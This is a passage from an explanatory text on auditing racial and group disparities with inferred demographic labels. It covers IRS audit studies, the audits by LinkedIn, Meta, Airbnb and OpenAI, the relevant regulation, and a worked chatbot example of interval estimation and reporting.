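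Elzayn and colleagues tested the approach in their 2023 paper on models that predicted voter turnout in six southern states. They used 150,000 voters per state but treated race as known for only 1,500 of them, and used this smaller group to check the signs. The brackets contained the true disparity, allowing for standard errors, and were on average 3.8 times narrower than the bounds of Kallus and colleagues, which consistently ran from about −50 to 50 points. The brackets also almost always excluded zero, and so indicated the direction of the disparity, but this is weak evidence for the method because only sampling error can make a bracket include zero.

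### Racial disparities in tax audits

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues studied about 148 million US tax returns for 2014. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selected about 780,000 of them for ordinary audits. The researchers used BIFSG to estimate each taxpayer's probability of being Black.

The weighted estimator gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else. The linear estimator gave 1.71% and 0.36%. If the true disparity lies between these two estimates, the audit rate for Black taxpayers was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher than the rate for everyone else, or 2.9 to 4.7 times that rate.

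In an earlier version of the paper, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) explain why they expected both covariances to be positive. Black taxpayers are less likely to be married than others, and names and addresses do not fully capture this difference. Unmarried taxpayers may face more audits over whether they are entitled to claim a child. Some research also links distinctively Black names to lower incomes among Black Americans. Over part of the income range, people with lower incomes face more audits.

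To check the signs, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter file, which records race. They tested the covariances on 1.6 million of these records and found both positive, with p-values below 0.01. The table compares the national brackets with the gap by reported race among the matched North Carolina taxpayers, weighted to resemble the nation. All figures are in percentage points.

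| Taxpayers | Weighted, national | Linear, national | Reported race, North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.81 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| Claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit | 1.95 | 2.89 | 2.39 |
| Not claiming it | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

Among taxpayers who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers, the second covariance was not clearly positive, and after weighting it was slightly negative. A negative covariance would put the true gap above both estimates, where the North Carolina figure lies. The researchers acknowledge that they lack evidence for the upper bound in this group. The upper bound may also fail for high-income taxpayers and for married couples who claimed the credit jointly.

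The researchers report that the bounds of Kallus and colleagues could not show whether Black taxpayers faced more audits or fewer. Based on the study's published figures for 20 bands of probability, the gap could range from about −0.5 points, if as few audits as possible were of Black taxpayers, to 4.3 points, if as many as possible were. Assuming that the covariances are positive excludes most of this range. The researchers also used an optimization program to find the smallest and largest gaps consistent with positive covariances and the grouped data. These were 0.81 and 1.35 points, almost exactly the same as the results of the two estimators.

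With so many returns, ordinary sampling error is tiny, and errors in the tables of names and neighborhoods matter more. After allowing for error in the tables that are based on samples, the 95% intervals were 0.73 to 0.91 points for the weighted estimate and 1.17 to 1.46 points for the linear one. The choice of proxy had a larger effect, since probabilities based on location alone gave a bracket of 0.70 to 1.74 points.

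### Whether the signs hold elsewhere

The national result depends on whether the signs of the covariances measured in North Carolina hold for the whole country. This assumption is weaker than assuming that North Carolina's error rates apply everywhere, because the covariances can differ in size as long as their national averages are positive. The signs are also plausibly similar across states, since the IRS selects returns nationally and does not consider race or where a taxpayer lives.

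The relationship between names, neighborhoods and income could still vary by region. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues therefore matched taxpayers to voter files from Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, South Carolina and Tennessee. They matched between 23% and 39% of taxpayers in these states and found covariances similar to those in North Carolina, which makes it less likely that North Carolina is unusual. But all seven states are in the South and the files include only registered voters, so these checks provide little evidence about Black taxpayers in Chicago or New York, or about people who are not registered to vote.

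Weighting the North Carolina sample helps if the differences between states come from characteristics used in the weights, such as filing status and having dependents. It can't correct for a relationship that differs between states among people who are alike on those characteristics. A separate working paper by Derby, Dowd and Mortenson (2024), which the authors cite, found a racial audit gap in a national sample of residents of certain tax-subsidized apartments. That supports the direction of the result, but not the limits of 0.81 and 1.34 points.

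An operator could easily check the signs in a country that doesn't represent all of the chatbot's users. Suppose a third of users live in a country where the classifier recognizes 95% of A's members with failed answers, and the rest live where it recognizes only 65% because people change how they write. Everything else is the same in both places, including the overall recognition rate of 80%. An operator who checked only the first country would find two positive covariances. But across all users, the classifier recognizes 75% of A's members with failed answers, so the second covariance is negative. The operator's bracket would be 3.8 to 8.0 points, which excludes the true gap of 10.

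An auditor should therefore check the signs separately for each region, product and period the audit covers. If recorded groups are available for a random sample of the users being audited, the auditor can also estimate the gap directly from that sample. The bracket is most useful when the recorded groups come from a different population, but the signs are also least certain then.

### When the range includes zero

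If the range includes zero, the auditor cannot tell which group fares worse. Reporting that the audit found no disparity would be a mistake, because the same data are also consistent with large gaps. In the dialect example, the range of −18.6 to 40.5 points rules out a gap of 45 points but not one of 30. The bounds do not make any value in the range more probable than another, including the midpoint of 11 points.

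Auditing ten times as many users would leave this range almost unchanged, whereas a confidence interval often includes zero because the sample was too small. To narrow the range, the auditor needs better proxies, a defensible assumption or recorded group membership for some users.

A small amount of data can sometimes show which group fares worse. If the operator knows that 30% of users belong to A, A fares worse whenever more than 30% of the users with failed answers belong to A. In the dialect example, the true share is 46%. If the auditor asked 100 randomly chosen users with failed answers for their group, and all of them replied, a typical 95% interval for that share would run from 36% to 56%. This corresponds to a gap of about 4 to 16 points, which excludes zero without any assumption about the classifier's errors.

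## What published audits disclose and what a report should state

LinkedIn, Meta and Airbnb have published results of audits that inferred users' race. The reports discussed here show which estimator each company used, but none includes the misclassification matrix readers need to correct the figures. For ChatGPT, OpenAI changed users' names instead of inferring their groups.

### LinkedIn

About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have reported their race in a voluntary survey, and those who answer differ from those who do not. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company uses the survey answer where there is one and BISG probabilities, based on surname and ZIP code, for everyone else. It then applies the weighted estimator. One team holds the race data and another holds the outcomes,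 and they exchange encrypted records so that neither sees both for any member.

The weighted estimator assumes that members with the same surname and ZIP code have the same average outcome regardless of race. This assumption is doubtful for systems that use members' education and work history, which BISG does not, so the measured gaps may be too small.

LinkedIn's privacy measures also affect the estimate. LinkedIn replaces 5.26% of survey answers with a different group chosen at random. It also caps every probability at 82.5%, so a member who reported being Black counts as at most 82.5% Black, which tends to shrink gaps further. The researchers leave correcting for the random replacements to future work.

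The estimated share of members in senior roles is 23.3% for White members and 21.9% for Black members, a gap of 1.4 points. An earlier LinkedIn analysis that used only survey answers found 34.6% and 33.4%, a gap of 1.2 points. The gaps are similar, but both shares are more than 11 points higher in the earlier analysis, so the two analyses clearly cover different kinds of members.

The other result is a false positive rate for a hypothetical model, 0.121% for White members and 0.126% for Black members. LinkedIn's formula divides false positives by everyone in the group, whereas a false positive rate normally divides them by only the people for whom the correct answer was "no". Suppose the correct answer is "no" for half of one group and 90% of the other, and a model wrongly outputs "yes" for 2% of those people in each group. LinkedIn's formula would give 1.0% and 1.8%, even though the usual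 false positive rate is 2% in both groups.

Members can opt out of the measurement, but the paper does not report how many have done so or how many lack a usable surname or ZIP code. It gives no intervals for its estimates, and it lists better calibration and measures of uncertainty as future work.

### Meta

In 2022, Meta settled a lawsuit alleging that its delivery of housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. According to the Justice Department's case page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which brings the mix of people who see an ad closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. Meta infers race using BISG with a 50% threshold.

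The consulting firm Guidehouse checks the results. The table gives its findings for May to August 2024, covering ads shown at least 300 times (*VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*, 2024).

| Characteristic | Largest difference allowed between the two audiences | Share of ads that must comply | Share that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex | 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Inferred race | 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
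| Inferred race | 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

These figures are calculated as if the labels were correct, but mislabeling can make an ad's audience look more balanced than it is. Suppose members of A make up 30% of an ad's eligible audience and 18% of its actual audience. The chatbot's classifier would label 31% of the eligible audience and 22.6% of the actual audience as A, so the 12-point difference would appear as 8.4 points and fall within the 10% limit. This calculation assumes the same error rates in both audiences. If the rates differ, mislabeling could also exaggerate the imbalance.

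Guidehouse ran its own BISG code on synthetic users, and its group counts matched Meta's to within about 0.02%. The match confirms the calculation but doesn't show how often BISG gets a person's race right, because both companies used the same method. Raising the threshold to 60% in the synthetic data increased the share of ads within the 10% limit from 78.6% to 80.5% but reduced the share within the 5% limit from 54.1% to 52.2%. Privacy noise in Meta's figures may explain part of the difference.

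Meta puts users in an unknown group if it cannot estimate their ZIP area or if fewer than 100 adults live there. It does the same with everyone in an ad's audience on a day when that audience has fewer than ten people. The race figures exclude all these users. To test the effect, Guidehouse found the ads whose audience counts by sex and by race differed by more than 20% and assumed that they all broke the limits. The share of ads within the 10% limit for race fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, which is still above the target. This worst-case check is useful, but it ignores ads with smaller differences between the two counts.

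The Justice Department expected court oversight to last until June 27, 2026. Meta said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it planned to extend the system to job and credit ads.

### Airbnb

Airbnb's Project Lighthouse measures how often guests succeed in booking a stay, grouped by the race others would perceive them to be. An outside research partner judges each guest's perceived race. According to Fortune (2022), the company based perceived race on first names and profile photos, and its 2021 results came from a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests. Perceived race suits an audit of how hosts treat guests if the partner perceives guests as hosts do.

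The table shows the share of booking attempts that succeeded for three of the five groups in Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024).

| Perceived race | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Other or unknown | 93.2% | 95.8% |

The gap in booking failure rates between White and Black guests fell from 2.7 percentage points in 2021 to 1.4 in 2023, mostly because bookings failed less often for everyone. Black guests' attempts failed 1.46 times as often as White guests' in 2021 and 1.37 times as often in 2023. If the ratio had stayed at 1.46, the gap would still have fallen to 1.7 points.

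Unlike LinkedIn and Meta's reviewer, Airbnb reports a success rate for guests it could not classify. But it combines them with guests perceived to belong to other groups, and it does not report how many it could not classify. It also gives no intervals, though sampling error is probably small with a sample this large. The error would be about 0.2 points either way if 75,000 of the 2021 requests came from Black guests and most of the rest from White guests. Errors in perceived race could matter more, and the update gives no rates for them. Airbnb's *2024 update* (2024) describes Lighthouse as still in use.

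### Changing the user's name

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) studied whether ChatGPT treats users differently because of their names. They took the first message from each of 1.1 million English-language chats and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. They used 350 names associated with women or men and with four racial groups. Another language model compared pairs of answers without being told which name had produced each answer.

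The model judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. Because answers vary at random, some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. If ChatGPT suggests teaching projects half the time and engineering projects half the time regardless of the user's name, a quarter of pairs will match the stereotype and a quarter will reverse it. The researchers subtract the second rate from the first, which gives zero in this example.

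The net rate for gender was below 0.1% across all chats. It was above 2% for one older model when users asked for a story, but below 1% for the other models on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race. People's ratings agreed strongly with the model's on gender stereotypes but less on racial ones, so the results for race are less certain.

This design avoids the problems of inferring groups. The researchers choose the name, so it has no relation to the message, and there are no unknown users. But it answers a different question from a disparity audit. Write Y(n, x) for the outcome when a user named n sends message x. The name test estimates

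E[Y(name from A, X)] − E[Y(name from B, X)],

where both averages cover the same messages. The disparity is

E[Y(N, X) | G = A] − E[Y(N, X) | G = B],

where each group's users have their own names and send their own messages.

In the dialect example, a filter refuses some messages because of how members of A write. Each message would get the same result under any name, so the name test would find no effect even though the real gap is 10 points. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses differences between groups in writing style and topic.

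Even when names affect the failure rate, they may explain little of a gap. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. If a name typical of group A raised the failure rate by 2 percentage points in those chats, it would add at most 0.3 points to the overall gap. The effect would be smaller still because many members of A have names not typical of the group.

Names also carry associations with both ethnicity and social class, so a test that varies names measures the response to the combination, as Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*. They propose testing writing style and stated identity as well. To test style, the auditor would write the same request in two dialects, which would detect the filter in the dialect example but miss any gap that arises because groups ask for different things. In their test of Chilean names on three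 models, answers varied most consistently on questions about employment. They also cite two other 2026 studies in which different cues for the same group led to inconsistent conclusions.

An operator could benefit from running both kinds of test. If a disparity audit finds a large gap and a name test finds no effect, the operator should look for the cause in the messages.

### Lenders and insurers

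US regulators have used inferred race to bring cases against car lenders. In 2013, the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered Ally Bank to pay $98 million, of which $80 million went to borrowers and the rest was a penalty. Cases against Honda, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota followed in 2015 and 2016. Republican staff of a House committee called the method "junk science". Xin and colleagues cite two studies of mortgage data in which BISG exaggerated racial gaps. A lenders' trade association commissioned one of them. Under the April 2026 changes to Regulation B, a gap without evidence of intent would no longer support such a case, though two organizations are challenging the changes in court.

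Insurance regulators have asked companies to test themselves. Colorado's 2023 draft rule for life insurers, described earlier, also set the control variables: policy type, face amount, age, gender and tobacco use. It applied its limits to the gap measured between labels. In the chatbot example, a system with a true gap of 10 points would pass a limit of 8, because the gap measured between labels is only 6.9.

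In June 2024, the American Council of Life Insurers proposed an alternative that would let insurers choose other inference methods and controls. It would also compare people who received similar outputs from the insurer's model, which could hide the disparities the rule was meant to find. If an insurer sets premiums directly from a model's score, people with the same score pay the same premium, so the test will find no gap in premiums however much the scores differ by race.

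New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, from July 2024, encourages insurers to measure whether their pricing and underwriting harm protected groups disproportionately, but leaves the method to them. Insurers may use group membership "reasonably inferred using accepted statistical methodologies" and are not expected to collect new data on race for this purpose.

### Laws on collecting and inferring sensitive data

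US rules vary by sector and state. Regulation B stops most lenders from asking about race but does not stop them from inferring it. New York City's hiring rules forbid inference. Privacy laws in states such as Virginia and Colorado generally require consent to process data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, and Colorado's rules also cover some inferences.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation places extra restrictions on data about ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, among others, but not on data about sex or age. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that these restrictions also cover data that reveal such characteristics indirectly, so they probably apply to inferred ethnicity.

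Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act makes an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not share the data with other organizations, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. A general chatbot is usually not a high-risk system. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the companies that deploy them. Operators should check which version applies before relying on the exception.

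Explicit consent is another possible basis under EU law, so asking a sample of users may be easier to justify than inferring everyone's ethnicity. A trusted third party could also hold the demographic data and run the comparison. Xin and colleagues note this approach in UK government work on AI fairness.

### Testing a disclosure standard

Tomar proposes nine items that a fairness audit should disclose. Three describe the bias-reduction methods the auditor compared and how the auditor chose between them. Another is how much the results change when the auditor repeats the audit with a different random seed. Two are the disclosures about missing groups mentioned earlier. The last three cover groups defined by a combination of characteristics, such as race and sex. They are the gaps between these groups, the accuracy for the worst-served group, and how often the worst-served group changes between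 runs.

Suppose an auditor applies the standard to the original chatbot example and to the dialect version. The classifier's overall error rates are the same in both, and so is the true gap of 10 points, but the matrix correction gives 10 points in the first and 16.1 in the second. A reader could not tell from the nine items that the second figure is wrong, because none of them requires evidence about inference errors or their relation to the outcome.

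The standard omits this evidence because Tomar developed it from experiments that measured results using people's true groups. The experiments used US census data and hid those groups only from the bias-reduction methods. They therefore show what happens when some people's groups are missing, not when an auditor infers them. Tomar has also not yet tested the standard with regulators or other intended readers.

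Auditors should still repeat the audit. In Tomar's experiments, rerunning the audit with complete data changed the recommended method in 54% of comparisons, while hiding people's groups changed it in only 37%. A chatbot's answers also vary from run to run. If resubmitting the same messages moves the gap by 2 points, a fall of 1 point after an update is not evidence of improvement.

### What a report should state

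The table lists what a reader needs in order to judge a gap based on inferred groups, and whether the published audits provide it.

| Item | LinkedIn | Meta (Guidehouse's review) | Airbnb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population and categories | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calibration evidence | One overall accuracy score | No | No |
| Misclassification matrix | No | No | No |
| Unknown share | No | Only the share of ads affected | No |
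| Unknown group's outcome rate | No | No | Yes, combined with "other" |
| Independence assumption in plain words | No | No | No |
| Estimates from different methods | Survey answers alone, for one outcome | A different threshold, on synthetic data | No |
| Interval that includes label error | No | No | No |

A report has to specify the population its error rates come from, because those rates may not apply to other users. LinkedIn's accuracy score, for example, comes from members who chose to answer its survey.

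The report should include at least two estimators that rely on different assumptions. Using two thresholds does not count, because both treat the inferred labels as true. The auditor should choose the main estimator before seeing the results and explain the choice in terms of what the system responds to.

A report should state the assumption in words that a reader can question. For example, it could say, "We assume that members of A who received failed answers were as likely to be mislabeled as other members of A." A reader who knows about the dialect filter could then object. Most readers won't understand "We assume nondifferential error."

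### An interval that includes label error

Suppose the chatbot's 10,000 users are a random sample from a much larger service. The operator has no usable proxy for 2,000 of them, who make up the unknown group from the earlier example. The classifier labels the other 8,000 with its usual error rates, and the errors are nondifferential:

| Label | Users | Failed answers | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
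| A | 2,200 | 380 | 17.3% |
| B | 5,800 | 620 | 10.7% |
| Unknown | 2,000 | 300 | 15.0% |

The gap between labels is 6.6 points, with an ordinary 95% interval of 4.8 to 8.4. The matrix correction gives a gap of 10.0 points, with a standard error of 1.37 points if the auditor knows the error rates exactly.

The auditor estimates those rates by asking a random 800 of the 8,000 labeled users for their group. All of them reply, and 200 belong to A and 600 to B. By the variance formula given earlier, uncertainty about the error rates contributes a standard error of 0.54 points. The two sources are nearly independent, so the combined standard error is

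√(1.37² + 0.54²) = 1.5 points,

and the 95% interval is 7.1 to 12.9. With only 80 validated users, it would be 5.7 to 14.3. The bootstrap described earlier does the same job and is safer in small samples.

This interval still depends on the independence assumption. In the validation sample, the classifier recognizes 32 of the 40 members of A with failed answers and 128 of the other 160, which is 80% in both cases. But the 95% interval for the difference between these rates runs from −14 to 14 points. If the true rates were 91% for members with failed answers and 77% for the others, the gap would be 6.2 points, which is outside the reported interval of 7.1 to 12.9. The auditor should report this check next to that interval, because a reader might otherwise assume that it covers every source of error.

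### A model report

A short report on this audit could read as follows.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Population | A random sample of 10,000 users of the chatbot |
| Outcome | Whether the user received a failed answer; 1,300 users (13%) did |
| Groups | A and B, as users would report them |
| Inference | A classifier labels users from billing surnames, which the chatbot does not receive |
| Unknown users | 2,000 users (20%) have surnames that the classifier cannot use; 15% of them received failed answers |
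| Validation | The auditor asked 800 labeled users, chosen at random, for their group; all replied |
| Calibration | 73% of validated users labeled A, and 7% of those labeled B, belong to A; the audit uses these shares as group probabilities |
| Error rates | The classifier labels 80% of A's members and 10% of B's members as A |
| Main assumption | Within each group, users with failed answers are as likely to be mislabeled as other users |
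| Check | Error rates were the same for both kinds of user, but the sample cannot rule out differences of up to 14 points in A and 8 points in B |

| Estimate | Gap | 95% interval | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix correction (main estimate) | 10.0 points | 7.1 to 12.9 | The main assumption above |
| Validated users only | 10.0 points | 4.0 to 16.0 | Nothing about the classifier |
| Weighted estimator | 4.6 points | 3.3 to 5.9 | Users with the same label fail equally often, whatever their group |

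The estimates above cover only the 8,000 labeled users. For all 10,000, the gap could be anywhere from −3.5 to 22.6 points. If group A has 3,000 members, as outside sources suggest, the range narrows to 0.5 to 14.8 points. Sampling error would widen both ranges.

The report should also explain why the weighted estimate is so much lower. Among validated users with the same label, members of A received failed answers 10 percentage points more often than members of B, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 18. This difference is evidence against the weighted estimator's assumption and supports using the matrix correction as the main estimate.

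The auditor can then conclude that, among users it could label, the chatbot fails members of A more often than members of B, probably by 7 to 13 points if the main assumption holds. The audit does not establish this for all users, because even with the outside count of A, the lower limit on the gap is so close to zero that sampling error could take it below zero.
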